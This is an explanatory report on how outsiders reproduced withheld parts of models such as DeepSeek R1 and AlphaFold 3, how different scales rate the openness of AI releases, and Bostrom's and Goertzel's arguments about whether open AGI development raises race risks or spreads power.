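The cost of replacing a withheld component is usually a guess, because few people try. An exception is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025 with a detailed paper, but without the full training code or data, and other groups began trying to rebuild the missing parts within days. They soon matched some of DeepSeek's smaller models, and one team slightly beat DeepSeek's training recipe on a mathematics test. None of the attempts described below rebuilt R1 itself from scratch.

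### What DeepSeek published

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had already trained on ordinary text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first applied reinforcement learning alone, producing a model named R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that reached the right result in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

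R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on a larger set that included writing and other general tasks, and applied reinforcement learning again.

Outsiders received the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with inference code. The paper also promises the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but has "xxx" where the web address should be.

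According to DeepSeek, these stages took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes training V3-Base and the trial runs on a smaller model, so it is closer to the cost of repeating the work than of discovering how to do it. Even without the code, the paper helps outsiders with that discovery by describing two methods that failed. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other searched through possible answers much as a chess program searches through moves.

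### Copying the model's answers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started the best-known reproduction, Open-R1. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it planned to finish in a few weeks, using a cluster of 768 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, divides the work into three steps:

1. Reproduce DeepSeek's smaller models by training on R1's answers.
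2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning that created R1-Zero.
3. Take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

Hugging Face announced the completion of the first step in May 2025. The repository records no completion of the other two.

The first step uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had made its six smaller models this way, from 800,000 examples. Hugging Face didn't have those examples, so it ran R1 on problems in mathematics, programming and science and kept 350,000 solutions that passed checks. It then fine-tuned the same base model that DeepSeek had used for its 7-billion-weight version.

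| Test | Hugging Face's 7B model | DeepSeek's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face describes this as replicating the DeepSeek model's reasoning. That is fair for three of the tests, but Hugging Face's model is clearly weaker on MATH-500. Its lead on AIME is also doubtful, since DeepSeek had reported a score of 55.5 for its own model, higher than either figure in the table.

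Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the first week, gives the average length of R1's answers as 6,000 tokens. When producing the examples on 16 GPUs, the team could process only eight requests at a time, so it moved to 32 GPUs, which could handle 32 requests at a time.

This method replaces the missing data without recovering it. Hugging Face still didn't know which questions DeepSeek had used or how it had chosen the answers. The method also depended on access to R1, so the released weights made the withheld data much easier to replace. For some purposes the substitute may be better. Hugging Face also used R1 to make a separate set of 100,000 solutions to competitive programming problems, and reported that a 32-billion-weight model trained on it could beat R1 on problems from a programming olympiad.

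### Rebuilding the training recipe

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried the harder task of reproducing the reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (March 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had used the same model in one of its experiments and scored 47 on AIME 2024. The ByteDance team applied the basic method named in DeepSeek's paper and scored only 30.

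That method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the training program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

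The team found several weaknesses in this procedure and corrected them one after another.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Also ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Also let unlikely words become likely faster | 38 |
| Also penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Also give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Also replace questions that the model always or never answers correctly | 50 |
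| DeepSeek's own run on the same base model | 47 |

The second change was small but decisive. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, commonly to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 is effectively uncapped, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. But a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so the model is slow to adopt unusual ideas that worked. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one alone, which requires changing only one number in the code once someone has noticed the problem.

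The rise from 30 to 50 is good evidence that the recipe matters a great deal, since the base model stayed the same. The three-point lead over DeepSeek is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about one problem out of 30. The team had also followed its AIME scores while developing the recipe, which may have favoured changes that suited this test. The table can't show how much each change is worth alone, because the gains might differ if the team had added them in another order.

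*DAPO* reports that ByteDance's team needed half as many updates as DeepSeek. Both teams used 512 answers per update, so the comparison is reasonable, but ByteDance's method also generates answers that it discards. It therefore probably saved less than half the computing power.

The ByteDance team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details from its paper, and pointed out that other groups were having similar trouble. But some of the 17-point gap between 30 and 47 may come from the training data rather than the omissions. ByteDance trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, while DeepSeek's run included programming and science.

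DeepSeek has since revised its paper to include many more settings. In one stage of R1's training, for example, the limit on probability changes was 10, while most programs use 0.2. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low value can harm the model's performance and a high one can make training unstable. Anyone who assumed the usual value would have run a noticeably different procedure.

The team at ByteDance, a DeepSeek competitor, released its training code and its 17,000 problems two months after R1 appeared. Outsiders could then download a working recipe of the kind DeepSeek had kept private.

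### Why the cheap reproductions are cheap

Hugging Face lists TinyZero, which reproduced R1-Zero's tendency to stop and reconsider its work in a model with 3 billion weights for less than $30. DeepScaleR, a larger effort, took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost about $4,500, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). R1's own final stages took nearly 40 times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips.

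These projects were cheap because they started from models that others had already trained. TinyZero used a public base model, and DeepScaleR used one of DeepSeek's distilled models. ByteDance applied its open recipe to Qwen2.5-32B, whose training data Alibaba has not published. Each project rebuilt only the last part of the process, and producing the starting weights would have cost far more.

The starting weights affect whether the recipe works at all. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it advises researchers to use larger ones. Yet it later succeeded with another 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Evidently, what a model learned before reinforcement learning matters as well as its size. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning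 mainly selects among abilities the model already has. If so, a group may gain more from excellent starting weights than from an excellent recipe.

Distillation was also more effective than repeating the training. DeepSeek and ByteDance each applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-weight base model, and the results scored 47 and 50 on AIME, respectively. DeepSeek's distilled version of that base scored 72.6. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning may need enormous computing power and still not match distilled ones. It adds that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Outsiders who distil can therefore catch up with relatively little computing power, but they don't necessarily learn how to build a better model than the one they copied.

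A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why Open-R1 stopped short of R1. DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for its main runs, fewer than the 768 in Hugging Face's cluster. At the same speed, the whole cluster could have supplied 147,000 GPU-hours in about eight days, although this allows for no failed runs and other projects presumably needed the cluster too. The missing data, the software for training such a large model and the time of people who could make it work were probably at least as hard to obtain as the hardware.

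### AlphaFold 3

Outsiders came much closer to rebuilding the whole of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024, with detailed outlines of the algorithms but no code or weights. Scientists could use it through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial use.

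Hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting that, without the code, other people could not properly test the published claims or build on them. DeepMind promised to release the program within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights. Under the rule in the AGI surveys, this release would move a project from closed to open, though a drug company still could not use the code commercially or apply for the weights.

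Other groups had already been building their own versions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 the same month, with its weights and training code under the MIT licence. They reported about the same accuracy as AlphaFold 3. The licence allowed commercial use, so DeepMind's restrictions no longer kept companies from using a model this accurate.

The outsiders working on AlphaFold 3 had some advantages over those who worked on R1. Most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists have measured in laboratories. The *Nature* paper described the algorithms in enough detail to program from, and AlphaFold 3 is far smaller than a leading language model. The main thing missing was the code, which a skilled team could replace in about six months. Withholding the code would have been a stronger barrier if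 the data had also been private.

### When withheld weights became public

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the 1.5 billion weights of the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text. It released progressively larger versions that year, ending with the full model in November. By August, two computer science graduates of Brown University had already trained and released their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's decision had therefore delayed access to a model of that size by about six months. It may also have given people time to study the smaller versions, which was one purpose of the staged release. Two graduates could not afford to replicate a leading model today, although the cost of matching any particular model falls as methods and chips improve.

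Outsiders didn't need to rebuild Meta's LLaMA, because its weights leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered them to researchers who applied, which would count as restricted access. This kind of restriction works only while every recipient keeps to it. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on an internet forum, and anyone could download it. Meta could no longer control who had the model by refusing applicants.

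### A lag of about four months

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which can be downloaded, took about four months to match the abilities of the best closed ones. This doesn't mean that outsiders could rebuild a particular closed model in four months, or that they would know how it worked.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, because most developers of strong open-weight models keep their training recipes secret too. It mostly compares companies that publish their weights with companies that don't. A better test would compare developers who knew a rival's recipe with similar developers who didn't, but nobody has run one at this scale.

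The lag has several causes besides secrecy. A closed developer may have more GPUs, better data or more experienced staff. An open-weight developer may also finish a strong model and wait before publishing it. Suppose an open-weight developer falls two months behind a closed rival because it has fewer chips, a third month because it has to discover some settings the rival already knows, and a fourth because it tests the model before releasing the weights. Secrecy accounts for only one month of that four-month lag.

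Training on other models' outputs, by contrast, shortens the lag. A developer can question a closed model through its API and train on the answers, although many companies' terms forbid this. Hugging Face mentions speculation in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on text from OpenAI's models, but takes no position on it. Such text can also end up in training data by accident, because so much of it is online. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for one experiment partly because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from that kind of reasoning.

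The lag might therefore grow if closed developers stopped offering their models to the public, even if they withheld no additional code. It might also shrink without anyone revealing secrets if open-weight developers had as many chips as their rivals.

### What outsiders can check without rebuilding

Reproduction can also test a developer's claims. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Tech Brew (2025) that his team began Open-R1 to find out whether DeepSeek's claims were true, and that "pretty quickly we saw that, yeah, they are true". He said this in March 2025, when the project had not completed any of its three steps. The evidence supports some of DeepSeek's claims better than others.

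| Question about R1 | What outsiders had | How far they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Are the test scores right? | Weights and public tests | Closely, with some unexplained differences |
| Does reinforcement learning improve reasoning? | The method and other base models | Well, on smaller models |
| Is the reported cost plausible? | Model size and reported computing time | Roughly |
| Were test questions in the training data? | Weights only | Indirectly |
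| Where did the training text come from? | A general description and a few samples | Hardly at all |

Even the scores were hard to match exactly. Hugging Face ran all six of DeepSeek's distilled models on AIME 2024 and got results between 7 points lower and 2.2 points higher than DeepSeek reported. It thinks the differences probably come from how many answers each team sampled per problem, which DeepSeek's paper doesn't specify for each test. Hugging Face also published different MATH-500 scores for the same 7-billion-weight model at different times (91.8, 93.5 and 94.5). A difference of two or three points between a developer's score and an outside tester's is therefore no reason to suspect dishonesty.

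Outsiders had to rely on arithmetic to check the cost. According to Hugging Face, several specialists estimated how much computing a model like V3 should need and found that DeepSeek's figure was of the right order of magnitude. A check this rough would reveal a tenfold error, but it would not reveal whether the figure left out half of the experiments.

Public training code makes such estimates easier. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project that trains models by reinforcement learning, did not report its training time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* could still estimate the project's GPU-hours because its repository included the training settings.

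In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask more generally what researchers can learn from a model when parts of it are missing. They accept that a closed model can show that something is possible. For example, anyone can check a mathematical proof it produces without knowing how the model works. They are much more sceptical of general claims about how well a closed model performs, for three reasons.

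First, a model that outsiders can't download may change. The results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 tested, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Outsiders who download a model can keep a fixed copy.

Researchers also can't tell which part of a closed product is responsible for its performance. An answer may depend on hidden instructions, a web search, a filter or a second model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. With open weights, a tester can run the model alone.

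Closed products usually return only text. A hospital considering a model for diagnosis would want to know how much probability the model gave to each possible illness. It could ask the model to state its confidence, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that the stated number has no guaranteed connection to the probabilities inside the network. Anyone with the weights can read those probabilities directly.

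Even with open weights, a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves a certain way may need its training data or copies from earlier in training. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend using fully open models such as Ai2's OLMo where possible. This is sound advice for studying how language models work in general, but it helps less with R1 or a leading closed model, because a finding about OLMo may not apply to them.

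Closed developers could remove some of these obstacles without publishing any weights. They could let researchers choose an exact version of a model, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and offer access to the model without the surrounding product. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does the first two and also gives researchers reliable assurances.

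## Do other measures of openness draw the line in the same place?

Different measures can rate the same model differently even when its developer publishes almost everything. The International AI Safety Report 2026 rates the language model BLOOM as less than fully open because its licence is restrictive. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists it as fully open, while *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) doesn't count it as open at all. Yet the European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, lists BLOOMZ, a model based on BLOOM, third out of 123.

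These measures differ mainly in how much the licence matters. The AGI surveys classified a project as open if anyone could download some of its AGI-relevant code, whatever the licence. Most of the newer scales are for neural networks and classify them by which parts are public and on what terms.

### Levels of access

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, arranged releases along a gradient with six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. When a system is fully closed, outsiders get at most an announcement, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. In a staged release, the developer releases the system gradually, as OpenAI did with the four sizes of GPT-2. Hosted access lets people type requests into a website or chat program, and API access lets their own programs send the requests. Users can run a downloadable model on their own computers, but the developer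 withholds some other part, such as the training data. In a fully open system, every part can be downloaded.

Staged release doesn't fit well in this series, because it describes a timetable while the other levels describe what outsiders can do. Solaiman also classifies each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 stays under "staged" although anyone can now download it.

Developers can also gate access, meaning they choose who gets it. They can gate a hosted, API or downloadable model, but not a fully open one. The surveys' restricted class is roughly the equivalent of a gated download for code. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because researchers can pass copies to people the developer never approved. With a hosted model, the developer can at least withdraw access later.

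The gradient's last two levels are far apart. A developer that releases only weights and one that also releases complete training code but no data both count as "downloadable". Most of today's strong open-weight models are at this level, so the gradient can't show which of their developers disclose more.

### Classes that require every part

White and colleagues distinguish completeness, which is how many of a model's parts are available, from openness, which is whether the licence on each part lets anyone use, study, change and share it. People often call both openness. The framework covers 17 parts and has three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

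| Class | Main parts it adds | What people can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Network design, final weights, technical report, test results, descriptions of the model and data | Use and fine-tune the model, build products |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, inference and evaluation code, test data | See how training worked, check reported scores |
| I, Open Science | Training data, data-processing code, weights from partway through training, research paper | Audit the whole process, train a similar model |

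A project qualifies for a class only if its developer releases every part that class requires. A project with complete data and training code but no final weights would get no class, even though an outsider with enough computers could train a model from it. A model that lacks only its intermediate weights falls to Class II, alongside models with no public training data. White and colleagues accept these all-or-nothing rules because a developer can see exactly which parts it still has to publish, which they consider more useful than a calculated score.

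The licence rule is just as strict. In *MOT*, a presentation of the framework's online rating tool, Le Hors (2026) describes each part as either open or not open. GPT-J, a language model from the research collective EleutherAI, counts as open because it has an Apache 2.0 licence, while BLOOM does not because its licence limits use. The rule excludes much of what people share online. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. They make an exception for the raw training data in Class I, which may have any licence or none.

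### Is a description of the data enough?

The Open Source Initiative announced its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Brockmeier (2024) reports in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that its board spent much of a public question session the next day answering concerns about the definition.

The definition extends the aims of open-source software to AI. According to Smith and colleagues, people must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer doesn't have to publish all the training data, but must give "sufficiently detailed information" about it.

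Critics of this compromise argue that the data works like source code, because training turns its statistical patterns into weights. Someone who can't see the data can't search it for test questions or retrain the model with part of the data removed. Defenders point out that developers often can't publish their data legally or ethically. A hospital that trains a model on patient records, for example, can describe the records but must not put them online. A definition that required full data would exclude the hospital's model even if the hospital released everything else.

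Both sides have a good case, because they care about different freedoms. The weights and code are enough for someone who wants to adapt the hospital's model, but finding out why it makes mistakes with certain patients may require the records. The European Open Source AI Index supports the critics' position. Its guide to scientific openness calls for the data, code, weights and methodology, so that others can reproduce the model.

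"Sufficiently detailed" also requires a judgement, as "AGI-relevant" did in the surveys. On the Initiative's forum, a user wrote in *OLMo 2 32B* that the model of that name, one of the most complete releases available, seemed to comply with the definition. Another user objected that Ai2's use of "open source" was deceptive marketing. These were users' opinions, not rulings by the Initiative.

### Adding up points

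Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an Openness Index that gives each model a score from 0 to 100. A model can earn six points for its weights, three for access and three for the licence. It can earn another twelve for transparency, with up to three each for access to the training data, the data's licence, an explanation of the methods, and the training code. The index then converts the total:

score = points ÷ 18 × 100

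OLMo 3 earns 16 points, which gives it a score of 89. It loses two points because people who use its data must credit the source. According to Artificial Analysis, fourteen models now share this score, including two from the Swiss AI Initiative. Near the bottom of the scale, GPT-5.1 earns its only point because people can query it through an API. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another closed model, earns two because its API shows all the text it generates, including its reasoning.

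The same total score can hide large differences between projects. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 earns 12 points, or 67 out of 100, with downloadable weights, much of its data and a detailed account of its methods. A project that released all of its data, methods and training code without restrictions, but offered neither weights nor an API, would also earn 12 points. A student could run NVIDIA's model, but would have to pay for a full training run to get a working model from the other project. Artificial Analysis avoids some confusion by publishing the component scores alongside the total.

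The European Open Source AI Index uses narrower criteria. Its *GPT OSS* entry, from December 2025, lists 14, while its *OLMo* entry, from April 2026, lists 12. The newer version omits the criteria for packaged software and API access. The 12 cover the data, weights and training code, six kinds of documentation, and the licence. Because only one concerns licensing, a restrictive licence counts against a model much less here than in the Model Openness Framework. This probably explains BLOOMZ's high position.

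### Four releases on the same scales

The table compares a closed model available through an API with three downloadable models. An asterisk marks a rating we worked out from a scale's published rules, rather than one published by someone else.

| Scale | GPT-6.2 Astra | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek R1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | API access* | Downloadable* | Downloadable* | Fully open* |
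| Model Openness Framework | No class* | Class III or none* | Class III | Class I* |
| Open Source AI Definition | No* | No* | No* | Probably yes* |
| Artificial Analysis score | 6* | At least 33* | At least 44, for the later V3.2* | 89 |
| Place in European index's list | Not listed | 61st | 66th | 4th |
| AGI survey rule | Closed* | Open* | Open* | Open* |

The European index's list appears to run from most to least open, though the index gives no explanation for the order. Astra's score of 6 depends on the assumption that OpenAI still hides part of the model's output, as it did with GPT-5.1. The Class I rating for OLMo 3 is based on Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an announcement that lists training data, code, intermediate weights, training logs and a detailed report.

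Every scale rates OLMo as more open than Astra, except the European index, which doesn't include Astra. The scales differ more on the two models in between. Under Artificial Analysis's specification, DeepSeek's V3.2 gets two of the three points for explaining its methods. Artificial Analysis describes gpt-oss as offering minimal disclosure beyond its weights and licence, so DeepSeek probably has the higher total. But the European index lists gpt-oss five places above DeepSeek's R1. Five places out of 123 may mean very little, but the change in order shows that the ranking depends on the criteria.

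The licence could explain part of the difference. The European index's *DeepSeek-R1* entry lists a "DeepSeek License Agreement". In a thread titled *DeepSeek-R1* on the Open Source Initiative's site, forum users pointed out that the model's repository puts both code and weights under the MIT licence. They thought the more restrictive agreement belonged to DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. Two people could therefore follow the same rules and reach different ratings because they had read different licences.

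Measures of openness may disagree about the licence for gpt-oss. OpenAI releases the models under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Artificial Analysis gives the licence full marks. White and colleagues exclude any model whose developer adds restrictions or acceptable-use rules to an open licence. Under their rule, gpt-oss gets no class if the policy binds users in ways that Apache 2.0 does not, but there is little reason to exclude the model if the policy only repeats what the law already forbids.

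A strict reader might also question whether either model qualifies for Class III, because that class requires a description of the training data. The European index's entry for gpt-oss has nothing under this heading. DeepSeek has said somewhat more, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company did not make clear whether it had collected some of V3's data, such as e-books, from the web or from existing public datasets. DeepSeek also did not fully explain how it obtained the data used to turn V3 into R1. Smith and colleagues report that R1 received Class III in January 2025, so whoever rated it evidently accepted a fairly general description.

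The Open Data Institute (ODI) said that R1 was not open source because DeepSeek had not openly shared its code or its training and evaluation data. This doesn't contradict the Class III rating, which requires neither training code nor training data. But a reader who saw only the name of that class, "Open Model", could easily think the two judgments conflict.

The survey rule is the least informative for these four releases. It puts gpt-oss and OLMo in the same class because both include at least some code for running a language model. The other scales all separate them, because an outsider can repeat OLMo's training but not gpt-oss's.

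### Rating a company instead of a model

Astra and gpt-oss both come from OpenAI, so a single rating for the company would have to combine two very different releases. The AGI surveys usually classified organisations or their research groups. Under their rule, OpenAI could count as open because of gpt-oss, even though it keeps Astra closed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also rates companies. Its team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, but not Ai2. The index measures what a company discloses about its practices, not what it lets people download. A company could describe its training data in detail without releasing any of it, or publish weights and say almost nothing about them.

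DeepSeek comes close to the second case. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the five developers of open-weight models higher scores overall than the eight closed developers, but placed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta in the bottom half. Using these scores to measure openness would rank DeepSeek below some companies that don't release their models' weights.

A company's score can also leave out what it has disclosed about one of its models. OpenAI earned no points for basic model information, such as a model's size and design, although it had published both for gpt-oss. The index presumably assessed OpenAI on its main commercial models. That is reasonable for judging how OpenAI treats its customers, but a researcher choosing a model to study needs a rating for gpt-oss itself.

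### Complete releases that may not matter for AGI

None of these scales measures whether the public parts would help anyone build AGI. The European index ranks OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper 20th and Google's BERT, a much older language model, 31st. Both are well above gpt-oss, which can reason about problems and use tools. The ranking makes sense for documentation and data, but hardly anyone would say that publishing BERT brings outsiders closer to AGI than publishing gpt-oss.

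The scales also work poorly for AGI projects that don't use neural networks. Soar has no trained weights to release, so it could never reach even Class III of the Model Openness Framework, yet anyone can download its architecture, which its designers regard as the central part. The survey rule is easy to apply to Soar because it requires code and can be met by any kind of system.

Harnesses cause a similar problem. The framework's 17 parts include supporting libraries and tools for developing a model, but none clearly covers the software that runs an agent afterwards. A company could publish an excellent harness that lets an agent do months of unsupervised research without changing its model's rating, whereas under the survey rule the harness alone might be enough for the company to count as open.

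The survey rule has the opposite weakness. It requires somebody to judge relevance but not to list which parts are missing.

### A record that keeps both

A survey could avoid choosing between these approaches by recording each component separately. Each record would contain facts that others can check (the component, how people can get it, its licence and the date), followed by a judgement about its relevance to AGI and the reason for it. The next table does this for some of SpaceXAI's components, with relevance judgements that assume AGI will come from language models.

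| Component | Access | Licence | Date | Relevant to AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build harness | Public download | Apache 2.0 | Released July 2026 | Yes | Works with other strong models, though outsiders could write a substitute |
| Grok 2 weights | Public download | xAI's own | Released August 2025 | Slightly | People can already download stronger models |
| Grok 4.7 weights | Withheld; model available as a service | None | Checked November 2026 | Yes | Contain the abilities of the company's strongest model |
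| Grok 4.7 training code | None found | None | Checked November 2026 | Yes | Could help others train a comparable model |
| Algorithm that ranks posts on X | Public download | Not checked | Checked September 2026 | No | Chooses posts for a social network |

Anyone can work out the survey class from this record. SpaceXAI is open because at least one row has both a public download and a "yes" for relevance. A reader who expects AGI to come from symbolic architectures could change every relevance judgement to "no", which would make SpaceXAI closed. The facts about access and licences would stay the same, so it would be clear that the disagreement was about relevance.

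The record would also make it easier to test whether two people classify projects consistently. They could calculate kappa separately for access, licence and relevance. If they nearly always agreed on access but often disagreed on relevance, they would need clearer rules about what matters for AGI more than better instructions for searching GitHub.

Listing each project's components would take much more work than assigning one label. Ten components for each of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey would mean 720 rows, and the largest companies would need far more than ten. A survey could save time by listing every component only for the biggest projects, where the current labels are least reliable, and recording just the most important ones for the rest.

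When something changes, the record's maintainer should add a new row and keep the old one. A row for Cyc from 2001 to 2017 would then still show a public download, and a newer row would show a licence requirement. Relevance judgements also need dates, because code can become easier to replace.

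## What depends on calling a project open?

People care whether AGI projects are open mainly because of the effects they expect. Some fear openness will let more groups build AGI, quickly and carelessly, while others hope it will stop a few companies from controlling AGI. Both groups usually have in mind a release that gives outsiders most of what they need, so their fears and hopes may barely apply to a company that publishes its tools but withholds its model. Laws can also give open projects benefits, but they define "open" in their own ways.

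### Why shared code could tighten a race

Bostrom discusses the fear most fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considers two problems with very advanced AI. The control problem is how to make it do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Sharing code and research could make the control problem worse by making developers more evenly matched. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more groups can work close to the frontier.

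A leading AI developer has less freedom to be careful when its rivals are close. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one three months ahead would lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful team. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower version and stay ahead.

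Bostrom expects a large enough group of rival teams to include at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each team has an independent 5% chance of being that reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three teams, and about 64% with 20. Real teams influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative.

Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques and thinks that openness about goals could make rivals trust each other more. Outsiders may also notice dangers that insiders miss, since people fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about how well it works. He calls his analysis tentative, and adds that people who care mostly about those alive today may accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) also asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

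### How much of a lead does a partial release give away?

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Companies that keep their strongest models closed don't do this. But he also says openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree, so his argument should apply to a partial release to the extent that the release narrows the leader's lead.

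Suppose the leading developer is 24 months from AGI and its closest rival is 30 months away. The leader has just enough time for Bostrom's six months of control work. Someone then publishes a tool that lets its users do 20% more work each month, which is a lot for one tool.

| Published tool | Leader finishes in | Rival finishes in | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that both already have | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
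| One that is new to both | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| The leader's own, new only to the rival | 24 months | 25 months | 1 month |

In the first row, a company publishes another deep-learning framework when good ones are already free. This doesn't change the race, although a survey might now classify the company as open. In the third row, the leader gives away five months of its six-month lead, which is the outcome Bostrom fears. Whether a release tightens the race therefore depends on who lacked the code before, which the survey's classes don't show.

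In the second row, the tool speeds up both teams equally, but this shortens the lead by a month, leaving too little time for the control work. Shared tools can therefore make a race more dangerous even when the trailing team gains no relative ground. Bostrom expects modest increases in openness to have only a small effect on the speed of AI development, so this is probably a weaker concern than the one in the third row.

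If AGI is far off, most code published today would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing it now may do little harm. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive later. Bostrom points out that this option also weakens the hope of shared power, because a policy the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share AGI. Goertzel similarly noted that OpenAI, when it was starting out, had not committed to open development for the long term.

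### Goertzel's case against concentrated power

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) replied to readers who worried about giving AGI designs to the public. He thinks secrecy is the greater danger. He accepts that a particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with everyone, but argues that the way people develop an AGI affects what kind of AGI they get. An open project can draw on more varied people, and no single company's commercial goals limit what they look for. A group that dislikes the project's direction can copy the code and develop its own version. Goertzel therefore expects open development to produce a more robust and beneficial system.

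Goertzel compares three risks: that malicious people get hold of an AGI, that well-meaning people make a mistake with one, and that a company or military uses one for narrow purposes. Openness may increase the first risk but reduce the other two. This is a fair objection to anyone who considers only the first risk, but it doesn't show that openness lowers the total risk. Goertzel gives no probabilities and says he has no decisive argument.

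His main evidence is Linux, the open-source operating system, which competes successfully with large companies' products. In an interview with Big Think, he said he wanted OpenCog to become the Linux of AGI, and called open-source software the closest thing we have to ownership by the whole human race. The analogy fits a system whose developers write most of its abilities as code better than it fits a language model, because volunteers can write code in their spare time but can't easily pay for a training run.

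In 2019, after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Goertzel acknowledged in *What's So Disturbing about Microsoft's OpenAI Investment?* that "open source is not good enough" for people without training data and money for servers. He wanted the core of AI to be largely open and under decentralised control, while companies made their profits from applications built on it. He compared this to Red Hat, which sells products based on Linux but doesn't own Linux. He runs SingularityNET, which offers a decentralised network of this kind, so he has a stake in the argument.

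Many of today's partial releases do the opposite of what Goertzel proposed. SpaceXAI, for example, opened its coding agent, which is an application, and kept the model at the core of its business closed. In his list of open AI projects, Goertzel separated those that aimed at AGI from tools for "narrow" AI such as TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning framework. A company that published only such tools would do little to share power as he understands it.

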